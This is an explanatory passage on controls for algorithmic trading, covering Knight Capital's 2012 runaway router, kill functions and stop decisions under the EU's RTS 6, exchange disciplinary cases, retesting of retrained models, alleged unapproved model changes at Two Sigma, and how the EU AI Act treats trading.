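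People are also too slow for some faults. In May 2021, an error in another part of Citigroup's trading software sent an exchange about 600 child orders a second for a single client order. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and Citigroup's staff had stopped the orders by 14:45, after more than a million had been sent. A software bug had switched off the control that would have alerted staff, and people are unlikely to notice that an alert is missing.

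This evidence supports fatigue much more strongly than panic. Traders at Citigroup clicked through warnings they saw often, while the currency users of March 2020 behaved fairly calmly. They may have stayed calm because the currency market kept working. In a worse crisis, or with their own bonuses at stake, traders might well sell too fast or switch off a program that was working correctly.

The division of work that follows depends mostly on how much time there is and whether the answer requires knowledge from outside the system:

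| Task | Who should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to sell, and how urgently | A person | The answer depends on the client and the news |
| Whether a basket is far too large | An automatic hard limit | The comparison is simple and a tired person can miss it |
| Whether an unusually large but possible order is right | A person, after one clear warning | The client may really want it |
| Price and size of each child order | The algorithm, within limits | Orders arrive too quickly for review |
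| Whether a model still suits the market | A person, with statistics on its recent errors | The cause may be new to the model |
| Whether to pause when orders suddenly multiply | An automatic control first, then a person | Waiting for a diagnosis lets the orders continue |

The third row is the hardest to get right. Traders will dismiss the warning if it appears too often, but if it appears too rarely, it will miss errors below the hard limit. Firms can test this by occasionally putting a fake mistake, such as a basket with an extra zero, into a training copy of the system and counting how many traders stop it. Traders who expect a test will be more careful than usual, so the result is probably a best case. If many still approve the basket, the firm should not count their approval as a control.

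## How quickly can a firm stop a system that has gone wrong?

When an error gets past both the automatic checks and the people on duty, the damage depends on how long the system keeps trading. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty program and lost more than $460 million. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the fault to a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

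### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router took parent orders and sent child orders to exchanges and other venues. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, had a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg.

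In 2012 Knight wrote new code to take part in a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch for retail investors' orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order that switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers and nobody checked the work. As a result, the flag activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

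The first warning came at 8:01 on the morning of the launch, 89 minutes before the market opened. As the router processed some customers' orders for early trading, an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the opening. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

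After the market opened, the eighth server kept sending child orders for each flagged parent order even after the parent was complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but the information never reached the router. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. A running total of child orders is meant to catch this looping fault.

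Knight's senior staff noticed almost immediately that a large position was building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to an open order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The firm's main monitoring tool produced no alerts and did not display the limits, so users had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where the new positions came from.

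Knight had no procedure for such an incident and relied mainly on its technology team, which looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, a natural response to a bad software release. This restored the previous version, which contained Power Peg, so flagged orders then activated it on those servers too.

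By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule.

### What each minute cost

Dividing $460 million by 45 minutes gives about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. The penalty was equal to about 70 seconds of losses. At this average pace, the bill for a slower or faster stop looks like this:

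| Time until the router stops | Loss | Position, long plus short |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 second | $0.17m | $2.5m |
| 5 seconds | $0.85m | $12m |
| 1 minute | $10m | $148m |
| 5 minutes | $51m | $739m |
| 45 minutes | $460m | $6.65bn |

The early rows probably overstate the loss. The attempted repair spread the fault partway through the incident, so positions probably grew faster after it. Knight also had to sell the shares afterwards, and a small position costs less per share to sell than a huge one.

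If Knight's account had started the day nearly empty, an automatic stop at the account's $2 million limit would have triggered after about a second. In one of its trading groups, Knight already shut down some strategies automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but it had no similar control for the router or the firm's total exposure.

### Who has to be watching

The European Commission's RTS 6 requires the trader in charge of an algorithm to monitor trading in real time whenever the firm is sending orders. Either the risk management department or a separate risk control function that does not report to the trader must do the same. The monitoring systems must produce an alert within five seconds of the relevant event, including when one of the firm's algorithms triggers an exchange's circuit breaker. Exchanges and supervisors must be able to reach the monitoring staff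 at all times, and the firm must test its contact arrangements periodically.

Firms must also track their exposure after each trade and compare their own records with those of exchanges and brokers, in real time if the data arrive in real time. At Knight, this comparison would probably have been the most useful check, because the exchanges were reporting millions of trades that no customer had asked for.

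Five seconds is quick for an alert, but a person then has to react. At Knight's average rate of loss, a firm would lose about $0.85 million before the alert arrived, and about $31 million more if the person on duty took another three minutes to understand it and act. A firm that wants to stop faster should therefore shorten the decision time before trying to cut the alert time from five seconds to one.

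The second set of monitoring staff must be independent and must not take part directly in the trader's work. In 2026, ESMA gave the head of the trading desk and the IT department as examples of who does not qualify. The head of the desk can order traders to stop, but is responsible for the same strategies and profits. IT staff may be the only people who know how to switch off a server, but ESMA does not consider that they have the powers, tools and procedures to challenge a trader.

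Knight's response shows the problem with letting IT decide when to stop a system. A technology team naturally tries to find and repair the fault, and may keep the system running while it does. The SEC concluded that the team needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

Under RTS 6, the trader who runs a strategy and an independent monitor both watch it. The trader understands the strategy best, which matters in a volatile market because a lot of correct behaviour looks unusual and an outsider may mistake it for a fault. The independent monitor is there to be willing to stop a strategy that is still making money. A small firm can hire a third party for this role, provided that the third party can challenge the trader.

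### Stopping one order or all of them

ESMA expects firms to plan their responses in advance, write them down, and match them to the disruption that a breach could cause. An alert can lead a firm to restrict an algorithm in one instrument, in one market or for one client, or to stop using the algorithm altogether. The firm can also cancel orders, withdraw from a market or use its kill function. A plan might look like this:

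| Response | What keeps running | A fault it suits | Sensible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one order | Everything else | A mistyped price | Automatic |
| Pause an algorithm in one instrument | The same algorithm elsewhere | A frozen price feed for one share | Automatic |
| Pause the whole algorithm | Other algorithms | A bad software release | Automatic at a loss or message limit, otherwise a person |
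| Withdraw from one market | Trading in other markets | An unreliable connection to an exchange | Automatic if the connection fails, otherwise a person |
| Cancel everything and block new orders | Nothing | Positions growing for no known reason | Automatic at a firm-wide limit, otherwise a person |

A firm can use the narrower responses only if it knows which program is at fault. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind every order. Without this information, a firm must either stop everything or let the fault continue, which was roughly Knight's position.

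The kill function is the broadest response. RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at any or all of the venues it trades on. Exchanges may also require members to have their own kill function, as Nasdaq Helsinki does in rules quoted in Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*. ESMA adds that a firm using a vendor's algorithm must be able to suspend it without the vendor's consent or help.

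To stop a system, a firm has to cancel its outstanding orders and also shut the algorithm down or block its connection, because an algorithm that is still running can send new orders a moment later. RTS 6 treats this second step as a separate task and requires arrangements for it. At Knight, a function that only cancelled outstanding orders would have achieved little, because the servers would have kept sending more.

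A fill-and-kill order leaves a firm nothing to cancel, because it trades whatever it can immediately and the exchange cancels the rest. CME Group, which runs several large American futures exchanges, describes a case involving such orders in its *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2024) against the trading firm Tower Research Capital. On 14 October 2021, a Tower trader changed an automated system without testing the effect. The system then treated the money value of a position as a number of contracts, so it greatly overestimated the position and sent a series of fill-and-kill orders in US Treasury note futures to hedge it.

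Tower's risk control triggered within a few milliseconds and blocked further orders, but several orders had already reached the exchange, and each traded through multiple price levels. Tower paid a $75,000 fine. The control reacted faster than any person could, but still too slowly to keep prices from moving. Only a limit applied before the first order left the firm, such as a maximum size or a price collar, could have prevented the damage.

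### Stop first or investigate first?

A person should be able to press the button at any time, but many stops cannot wait for a person. Automatic triggers work well for problems that software can measure, such as the size of a loss or position, the number of messages or the age of a price. Other stops depend on a person noticing, for example, that two small alerts have the same cause. The button also has to work. In 2022 the Citigroup trader needed several attempts to cancel the mistaken basket, whose sales on the Swiss exchange alone came to CHF 108 million, according to SIX Exchange Regulation (2023).

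The harder decision is whether to stop a system before anyone knows what is wrong. Suppose an alarm has a probability p of being genuine, finding out takes m minutes, and a real fault costs L a minute. Stopping a healthy system costs C in lost business. Waiting then costs pLm on average, and stopping immediately costs (1 − p)C. The firm should stop first if

p > C / (C + Lm)

Knight lost $10.2 million a minute. Assuming that an investigation takes five minutes and a needless stop costs $1 million, a firm in Knight's position should stop at once if the chance of a real fault is above about 2%. Knight should therefore have stopped the router even if 97 out of 100 such alarms were false. For a small market maker that would lose €1,000 a minute from a fault and €20,000 from a needless stop, the threshold is 80%, so it can usually investigate first.

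A firm can do this calculation for each algorithm on a quiet day and give the staff on duty a simple instruction. The instruction matters because people under pressure tend to think about the consequences they can see. They know that someone will have to explain a needless stop to clients, but they won't know until later how much the firm could lose by letting the system run for five more minutes.

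C is the hardest number to estimate, and it rises in volatile markets, when a firm is more likely to hold a position it cannot easily sell.

### What remains after the orders are gone

A kill function cancels orders that have not traded. It does not close positions the firm already holds, and it may cancel orders that would have reduced the firm's risk.

Suppose a market maker has bought €40 million of shares in a falling market. It normally hedges by selling index futures, a position that gains value when the market falls. So far it has sold €10 million of futures, and an order to sell another €30 million is waiting. A person monitoring the system sees strange share quotes and presses the stop button. This cancels the faulty quotes but also the futures order, leaving the firm with €30 million of unhedged shares.

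If the market's daily standard deviation is 4%, a typical move over half an hour is about 1% (4% multiplied by the square root of 0.5/8.5, for a session of eight and a half hours). Suppose also that selling all €30 million of futures at once would push the price against the firm by an average of 0.3%, and that this percentage is proportional to the size of the sale. For the half hour that staff need to find the fault, the firm has these options:

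| Action | Cost of selling | Typical gain or loss from the market |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sell no futures | €0 | €291,000 |
| Sell half | €22,500 | €146,000 |
| Sell all | €90,000 | About €0 |

If the market maker does nothing more after it stops trading, it is still betting €30 million on the market. Selling half the position removes half the risk for a quarter of the cost of selling it all, which makes it a reasonable first step if the firm is unsure. It would have been better to cancel the share quotes and leave the futures order in place. A single firm-wide button does not allow this, so the firm needs separate controls for quotes and hedges. At Tower, where the hedging program was at fault, it would have been right to stop the hedging orders and leave the quotes in place.

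RTS 6 requires firms to have a policy on when to use the kill function and to have alternative arrangements for managing the orders and positions that remain. A firm can let a designated person place hedges by hand. It can also have a second program sell the position, but that program needs the same controls as any other.

In 2019, an automated system at the trading firm CPT reached its maximum loss, which automatically started an algorithm designed to reduce the firm's positions, according to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2021). The loss limit had worked as intended, but the algorithm used delayed data, so it repeatedly bought too much and then sold too much in crude oil, heating fuel and gasoline futures, causing swings in prices and volume. CPT had not applied any pre-trade risk, exposure or position checks to the algorithm. The firm paid a $55,000 fine.

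Open positions also cause trouble when an exchange, rather than the firm, stops trading. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2024) against the trading firm Geneva Trading describes a temporary halt in a Treasury note contract on 14 October 2021, set off by another participant's large fill-and-kill orders. Tower's fault occurred in the same contract on the same day, and the two firms' notices very probably describe the same event, though neither names the other firm. According to Geneva's notice, the firm had large buy orders at several price levels when the selling began. Once the market reopened, its system aggressively sold thousands of contracts to hedge and caused a price spike.

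Geneva had price limits on these sales, but at a level that made them useless. It paid $70,000 for this and an earlier incident in which a hedging program had no price limits at all. In a companion case, CME Group gave the trader who set the limits a $10,000 fine and a five-day suspension (*Notice of Disciplinary Action*, 2024). The halt gave everyone time to think, but Geneva's program resumed with the same sales to make and the same useless limits. A firm should check its hedging programs during a halt, before they can send more orders.

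### Leaving the market without disturbing it

Market makers also have quoting agreements with exchanges, and EU law requires them to have systems that let them meet these agreements at all times. A firm that must quote for 90% of an eight-and-a-half-hour session can be absent for 51 minutes, and finding and fixing a software fault could easily take longer. The firm should still stop a faulty system, because missing a quoting target costs much less than a runaway algorithm. But a firm with little of its allowance left has a reason to hesitate, so its stop policy should say that stopping takes priority over meeting the target.

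When a market maker stops its system, other traders lose a source of prices. In the order book example at the start, buyers wanted 25,000 shares at prices from 20.00 down to 19.97. If one market maker had placed 60% of the bids at each price and then withdrew them, bids for 10,000 shares would remain. Someone selling 10,000 shares would receive about a cent less per share than before, a bearable loss, but the sale would use up every visible bid and leave none for the next seller.

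RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. For a large market maker in a falling market, this requirement can conflict with the need to stop immediately. The right choice depends on the fault. If the prices are wrong, the firm has to withdraw every quote at once, because each one exposes it to a loss. If the prices are right but the position is too large, the firm can withdraw only the quotes that would add to the position and keep the others, as it would at the edge of a risk band.

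Restarting also needs care, because some trades may have gone through while the firm was cancelling its orders, so its record of its position may be out of date. A program that restarts with the wrong position will hedge the wrong amount, much as Tower's did. The firm should first compare its records with the exchange's, and a person should decide whether to resume.

### Faults that nobody notices

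A firm can't use a kill function to stop a faulty system until it knows about the fault. According to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2025) against the trading firm Telesto Sciences, the firm's automated system sent excessive and faulty network messages to an energy futures exchange between February and September 2024. Telesto didn't know about the problem until someone alerted it. It then tried to fix the fault, but the system kept sending some of the faulty messages. The firm paid a $30,000 fine.

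The fault probably lasted so long because it did not cost Telesto much. A loss limit or position limit would not have caught it, since the problem was in the messages. *WH Trading to pay $30k fine for alleged CME rule violations* (FX News Group, 2025) describes a market-making system in illiquid markets that repeatedly lowered its bids and raised its offers in response to prices the exchange had derived from the firm's own quotes. This problem, too, might not have shown up in the firm's profits. Firms therefore have to monitor how a system behaves as well as how much it gains or loses.

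All the firms in these CME cases settled without admitting or denying the findings. The notices are short and cover faults serious enough for one exchange group to pursue. None records whether the firm had tested its kill function or whether anyone used it. The published findings of the FCA's 2025 review of ten trading firms cover pre-trade controls and testing in some detail but do not mention kill functions. There is good public evidence that automatic stops can work within milliseconds and that bad ones can cause disorder, but almost none on how quickly staff at a typical firm can stop an algorithm today.

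RTS 6 requires firms to review and test their emergency arrangements every year, so many of them should know how quickly they can stop a system. A useful drill would start with a fault that the staff on duty do not expect, and measure the time until the last order is gone and someone has taken charge of the remaining position. It should run on a copy of the system, with test data that cannot reach the market. Knight held a weekend disaster-recovery test in October 2011, ten months before its collapse. On Monday morning, one of its desks mistakenly kept using the test data to generate quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

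## How do firms and regulators check that the limits are kept?

A drill tests whether a firm can stop a faulty algorithm, but most of the checking that RTS 6 requires happens before an algorithm first trades and whenever someone changes it. Firms do nearly all of this work themselves. Regulators mostly read the resulting documents and question the people who wrote them.

Suppose the broker selling the pension fund's shares wants a better VWAP algorithm. The current version assumes that a tenth of the day's volume trades in the first half hour, so it sells 50,000 of the 500,000 shares by then. The new version uses a trained model to forecast how volume will spread over the day. On an unusual morning, it might forecast a quarter of the volume in the first half hour and sell 125,000 shares in that time. The broker needs evidence that the new version works before using it on a client's order.

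### From proposal to first trade

The broker first records the new version in its inventory of algorithms. Most of the ten firms in the FCA's 2025 review kept complete inventories. Many recorded each algorithm's intended behaviour, its owner, the people approved to operate it and the markets it traded on, and some added its risk limits. Others left out the approved operators. Without those names, nobody can look up on a volatile day whether the person speeding up an algorithm has permission to do so.

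The broker also has to decide what counts as one strategy. ESMA warns against grouping all execution algorithms into a single strategy, because one round of tests would then appear to cover them all. It also warns against treating the VWAP algorithm as a separate strategy for every share, which would create thousands of entries, too many for anyone to read. It defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective, such as market making or execution, and that supervisors can test and distinguish from the firm's other strategies.

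Firms next test the algorithm in simulation, which should show that it behaves as intended, does not contribute to disorder and still works in a stressed market. Some firms in the FCA's review replayed historical periods of stress, some invented scenarios, and some did both. Doing both seems clearly better, because the two methods have different weaknesses. Data from a real panic contains patterns that nobody would have thought to invent, but a replayed market does not react to the new algorithm's orders. The pension fund's sale is a tenth of the day's volume and would push the price down, so a replay would understate the cost of the sale. An invented market can react, but only in the ways its designers programmed.

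Some firms deliberately ran simulations on the most turbulent periods in past data and added new episodes soon after they happened. Other firms' simulations were too simple or covered too few scenarios. Firms that used vendors' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulations. A machine-learning forecasting model may also have trained on the same stressed days that the broker uses to test it, in which case a good result shows only that the model has memorized those days.

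RTS 6 requires a separate stress test of capacity. A firm's systems must cope with twice the highest volume of messages, and of trades, that they handled in the previous six months. A firm that peaked at 20,000 messages a second must test at 40,000. ESMA accepts that trades are harder to test than messages, since a trade has to pass through the whole chain from order to settlement records, and asks for reasonable assurance on trade capacity. The required test is easiest after six calm months, when staff have had the least recent practice with a busy market. A firm can avoid this by also testing against its busiest day on record.

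A conformance test then checks that the algorithm works properly with the exchange's system. For example, the broker might check what its program does when the exchange rejects an order or halts trading in a share. Such a test can catch a program that misreads a rejection and endlessly resends the order, but it doesn't check whether the orders are sensible. Most firms in the FCA's review did the required tests, and some ran many more than the exchange asked for. Others had poorly defined procedures, which sometimes led to poor records.

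After that, the algorithm can start trading in small amounts. RTS 6 requires firms to set limits in advance on how many instruments, orders and venues a new release can involve, and on the positions it can build up. Firms in the review sent small pilot trades and examined each one closely.

Pilot trades are good at finding mistakes in how systems exchange data, such as a price in pence that the program reads as pounds, but they can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one order in 1,000 at random, 500 pilot orders have a 39% chance of revealing it, and the broker would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Small orders also hardly move the price, and a pilot in a quiet week cannot reveal a fault that appears only when volatility triples, so the broker still depends on its simulations to check behaviour under stress.

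Under RTS 6, a person designated by senior management must then sign off the release. Many firms in the review also wanted approval from several departments, and scrutinised an established algorithm entering a new market as closely as a new one. This caution makes sense because an algorithm that has sold large companies' shares for years has never traded in an order book where its usual child order is bigger than the best bid.

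### When a change needs a new test

The VWAP algorithm will change after the broker tests it, because developers fix bugs, exchanges alter their systems, and the volume model needs newer data. RTS 6 requires the broker to retest the algorithm after every material change and to record what the change was, when it was made, who made it and who approved it.

ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. It lists six kinds of change after which firms should consider retesting. The last column applies them to the broker:

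| Kind of change | ESMA's examples | In the VWAP algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rules | How the algorithm determines price, timing or quantity | Selling earlier when volatility rises |
| Execution behaviour | Order types, slicing, routing | Larger child orders |
| Scope | New instruments, venues or asset classes | Trading small companies' shares |
| Risk controls | Thresholds, kill-switch logic, alert triggers | A wider price collar |
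| Outside dependencies | A new vendor, data feed, trading system or access arrangement | A different source of volume data |
| Adaptive parts | Retraining or modifying a machine-learning component | Retraining the volume forecast |

The fourth row would have covered the suspension threshold that Citigroup raised in March 2020 and then left unreviewed. The fifth row is easy to overlook because the firm's own code stays the same. If a new data supplier counts trades in private venues and the old one did not, the algorithm will receive higher volume figures and sell faster.

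The last row causes the most trouble. If a model retrains every week, a firm that took the definition literally would run the full set of tests 52 times a year. The firm could avoid this by retesting only after large changes, but small changes can add up to a large one, a risk that ESMA raises twice in its briefing.

Suppose the broker's rule is to retest whenever retraining changes the average child order by more than 10%, and each week's retraining makes the orders 3% larger:

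| Week | Change from the previous version | Change from the last tested version |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 3% | 13% |
| 13 | 3% | 47% |
| 26 | 3% | 116% |

If the broker compares each version with the one before, it never retests, even though its child orders more than double in half a year. If it compares each version with the last one it tested, it retests in the fourth week. If the weekly changes went up and down at random instead of adding up, this second rule would typically lead to a retest only every few months.

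ESMA does not say which quantity to measure. Measuring average order size could easily fail to reveal the problem, because a retrained model may behave like the old one on ordinary days but differently in a crash. The broker could automatically run each new version on the same set of recorded days, including several bad ones, and compare the orders it would have sent with those of the previous version. This test can run overnight, so only versions that fail it need a full review and sign-off. The broker needs to add new days to the set occasionally, or developers will end up with a model that suits those particular days.

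Most firms in the FCA's review had a clear and consistent definition of a material change, and many trained staff to apply it. Some also checked past changes for any they should have classed as material but had not. This check should be more common, since the person who classifies a change often wants it released quickly. Some firms had no written definition, or gave their boards no information about new releases.

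Retiring an algorithm is also a change. Knight's disused function stayed on its servers for nine years before a software release reactivated it, so the last step in retiring an algorithm should be to delete its code as well as close its entry in the inventory.

### Watching for manipulation

An algorithm can stay within every limit and still break the law on market abuse. In the order book example from the beginning, someone who owns shares could place a bid for 50,000 at 19.98 without intending to buy any. Other traders would see strong demand and raise their own bids. The owner could then sell to them at a better price and cancel the large bid. This is spoofing, and each order may have an ordinary price and an acceptable size.

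RTS 6 requires firms to run automated surveillance that flags suspicious patterns in orders and trades. Market makers place and cancel huge numbers of orders as they update their quotes, so many alerts will concern legal trading. A person has to look at what the firm was doing and decide whether it was legal. The test under EU law is whether orders give false or misleading signals, so a firm cannot defend itself simply by pointing out that nobody programmed the algorithm to mislead.

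Every firm in the FCA's review regularly revisited its market abuse risk assessments, which list the kinds of manipulation that could arise from its trading. Many had built their own surveillance software. Some rechecked random samples of alerts that staff had already closed, which takes little effort and helps show whether analysts are dismissing too many.

The weaknesses were mostly about resources. Some firms had not updated their systems or invested enough in them, and some had only a few people handling a large volume of alerts. If three people share 600 alerts in an eight-hour day, each alert gets less than two and a half minutes. They will probably get into the habit of dismissing alerts, as Citigroup's traders did with pop-ups.

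The FCA also found that some firms concentrated on technical reliability during testing and considered misconduct mainly in surveillance, after the trades. A simulation can show before release that a program tends to place large bids and cancel them just after it sells, while surveillance detects the same pattern only after other traders have lost money because of it.

### The yearly self-assessment

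Article 9 of RTS 6 requires a firm to assess its algorithms and strategies, governance and approvals, business continuity plans and overall compliance every year, and to write a validation report. The risk management department has primary responsibility for this work, the internal audit department reviews it if the firm has one, and senior management approves it. ESMA wants the report to state, article by article, whether the firm believes it complies with RTS 6. ESMA also expects national supervisors to check how firms take their use of AI into account.

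A firm that writes its self-assessment as a general essay can leave out whatever it has neglected. Some firms in the FCA's review skipped parts of RTS 6, including outsourced IT and the training of compliance staff. An article-by-article list would have made those gaps obvious. Overall, the FCA found better self-assessments than in its previous review in 2018, and larger firms generally had the most thorough ones. Some firms brought in external auditors, who often recommended improvements that the firms then tracked.

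Compliance staff's knowledge varied a lot between firms. At some firms, they challenged developers on how an algorithm would behave in the market. At others, they lacked the knowledge to challenge much or played a smaller part in the main processes, and some firms relied more on the risk department. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work and to be in continuous contact with people who know the details.

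ESMA concludes from this that algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects an algorithm's decisions. This reading goes further than the text, which concerns what staff understand, and is hard to satisfy in full with a neural network. A firm could still usefully explain to compliance staff which inputs the volume model uses, how much faster the algorithm sells if the forecast for the first half hour doubles, and which market conditions the tests left out. Someone with no training in machine learning can ask good questions about all of these.

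The FCA gave every firm individual feedback and asked some for attestations. An attestation is a formal statement, normally from a senior person, that the firm has taken or will take specified action. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, the regulator used attestations with two firms and had made no further data requests since completing the review.

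Two firms in ten is a fairly high number for specialists whose whole business is algorithmic trading, but it is weak evidence about the sector because the sample was small and the regulator chose it. The review also began with the firms' own documents, so it may well have missed problems that the firms had not noticed or had left out.

### Unapproved changes at Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a large hedge fund manager in New York, used computer models to forecast securities prices and traded for its clients on the results. Its systems allowed staff to alter the trading models without approval. According to Investment Executive, the SEC found that employees had pointed out weaknesses in March 2019.

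The SEC later charged one of the firm's researchers, Jian Wu, with exploiting this. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu secretly changed at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023. The alleged changes began two years and eight months after the first warning.

Wu had told the firm that the models produced their own forecasts, but the SEC alleges that after the changes they effectively copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York announced a parallel indictment in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*. It alleges that Wu made the changes after the firm had approved and released the models, and that Wu tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform. The firm paid Wu about $23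 million for one year, partly because of these results, and dismissed Wu in 2024. These are allegations. Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive when they announced the charges in September 2025.

Copied forecasts are harmful even when the original is good. Suppose a firm averages the forecasts of ten models whose errors are independent and equally large, so that many of the errors cancel out. If four of the forecasts are replaced with copies of a fifth without the firm's knowledge, one model's error carries half the weight, and the typical error of the average rises by 73%. The firm thinks it has ten independent forecasts, but it has only six. According to the SEC, Two Sigma bought and sold securities in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies.

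Some clients' portfolios lost $165 million as a result, which Two Sigma repaid, while others gained more than $400 million. In January 2025 the firm settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings and paid $90 million in penalties. The gains are a poor defence, because those clients had also taken risks that nobody had agreed to. They also help to explain why such a problem can last for 21 months, since an alarm set to detect losses will not go off when a portfolio does unexpectedly well.

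The limits on orders would have been little use here, because they don't check which program sent an order. An order of normal size and price passes them whether it comes from the approved model or from one that someone edited the night before.

Firms also need to control changes to the program itself. The person who writes a model should be able to propose a change but not install it. A second person should approve the change, and the software should block any version without that approval. The firm can then check that the running version is the approved one, commonly by calculating a short code, called a hash, from the approved files and comparing it with the hash of the live files. If anyone alters even one parameter, the hashes no longer match. The approved hashes have to be stored where the model's author cannot edit them.

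This would catch a change after release, but it would not reveal that a researcher had chosen flattering test data, because the firm would have approved that model in good faith. To prevent that, someone other than the researcher has to select the data and run the tests. Comparing forecasts daily would also help, because it would probably show within weeks if a supposedly original model's forecasts had started to match an older model's almost perfectly.

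These measures slow researchers down. Some will complain that they cannot fix a broken model quickly in a falling market, and they are partly right. A firm can address this by letting researchers switch off their own models, or cut the models' weight, without permission. Changes to what a model forecasts can wait until a colleague approves them.

### Who answers for a failure

Two Sigma's staff warned the firm, and the weakness stayed. Written procedures do little about this kind of neglect, so regulators also try to make particular people responsible. They do it in three rather different ways:

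| Rule | Who is responsible | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| UK senior managers regime | A named senior manager | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in a defined area |
| US market access rule, 15c3-5 | The broker's chief executive | Certify every year that the controls comply |
| FINRA registration | People who design or significantly modify algorithms for trading shares, and their daily supervisors | Qualify and register as a securities trader |

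Under the British regime, a firm needs regulators' approval for the people in its most senior roles and must write down what each is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in one manager's area, regulators can take action against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This gives the manager a personal reason to read warnings about access rights, but also to collect paperwork, which may or may not make the trading safer.

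Some firms in the FCA's review went beyond this and required one of these senior managers to approve every change to an algorithm, material or not. The FCA lists this as good practice, and it probably is at a firm that makes a handful of changes a month. But a manager with fifty changes a day to approve would have too many to review properly, like the Citigroup trader with 711 warnings, and a signature would not be evidence that the manager had checked the change. Requiring senior approval only for material changes and a sample of the small ones would use the manager's attention better.

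The American certification places responsibility on the chief executive, but chief executives have to rely on what others report. In its certificate for 2012, Knight did not state that its controls complied with the rule, and the SEC counted this as a separate violation. Certification can still work indirectly, because a chief executive who has to sign will usually ask the heads of trading, risk and technology to sign first.

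Since 2017, FINRA has required the people at brokers who are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying share-trading algorithms to pass the securities trader exam. Its reasoning is that a programmer who decides when a machine sends orders is in effect trading, and should know the rules on manipulation. The exam will not stop someone who intends to cheat, but it makes it harder to claim ignorance of the rules, and registration allows FINRA to discipline the programmer.

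The two American rules apply to brokers, so a researcher who builds forecasting models at an investment adviser, as Wu did, would not normally need to register under FINRA's rule. The adviser still owes its clients a fiduciary duty to act in their interest, and the SEC charged Two Sigma with breaching it. But this duty applies to the firm and does not determine who should have fixed the access rights in 2019.

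### Trading under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans some uses of AI, imposes strict duties on "high-risk" ones, requires openness about others and leaves the rest alone. The duties for high-risk systems include technical documentation and human oversight, but they do not fill these gaps because trading is not on the high-risk list. ESMA confirmed this in February 2026 and added that the list is subject to annual review.

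Later changes in 2026 did not add trading to the EU AI Act's high-risk list. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The financial uses on the list are still evaluating people's creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The regulation also postponed the duties for systems on this list to 2 December 2027, according to Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*.

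The list covers services that people need to take part fully in society, so it is unlikely to be interpreted as including trading. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on what counts, and Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, report that these treat a bank account or a mortgage as essential, but not stock trading. The list also includes critical infrastructure, but the law uses that term for such things as energy, water, road traffic and digital networks.

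The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid every 15 minutes. Market participants rely on the forecasts, so a fault could lead them to hedge poorly and even affect the supply of electricity. The draft still classes the system as not high-risk, because the link between the system and the harm is indirect. When a trading algorithm harms the public, the harm is usually just as indirect, because it happens through prices.

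Leaving trading out seems defensible, because RTS 6 already requires testing, monitoring and a way to stop, and a second set of duties would mostly repeat them. However, RTS 6 does not mention AI, so the treatment of retraining and explainability depends on ESMA's non-binding briefing. If a trading firm retrains a model every night and never retests it, a supervisor has to argue that the changes were material.

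The AI Act can still apply to other AI systems that a trading firm uses. If clients place orders through a chatbot, the firm may have to tell them they are dealing with a machine. The Act's high-risk list includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so a bank that used AI to score its traders on how well they override an algorithm could face the high-risk duties for that scoring system from December 2027. Those duties would not apply to the algorithm itself.

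## When does automated trading make a disorderly market worse?

Firms test and monitor their own algorithms, but market disorder also depends on how different firms' algorithms react to each other, so prices can collapse even when every program follows its instructions and stays within its limits.

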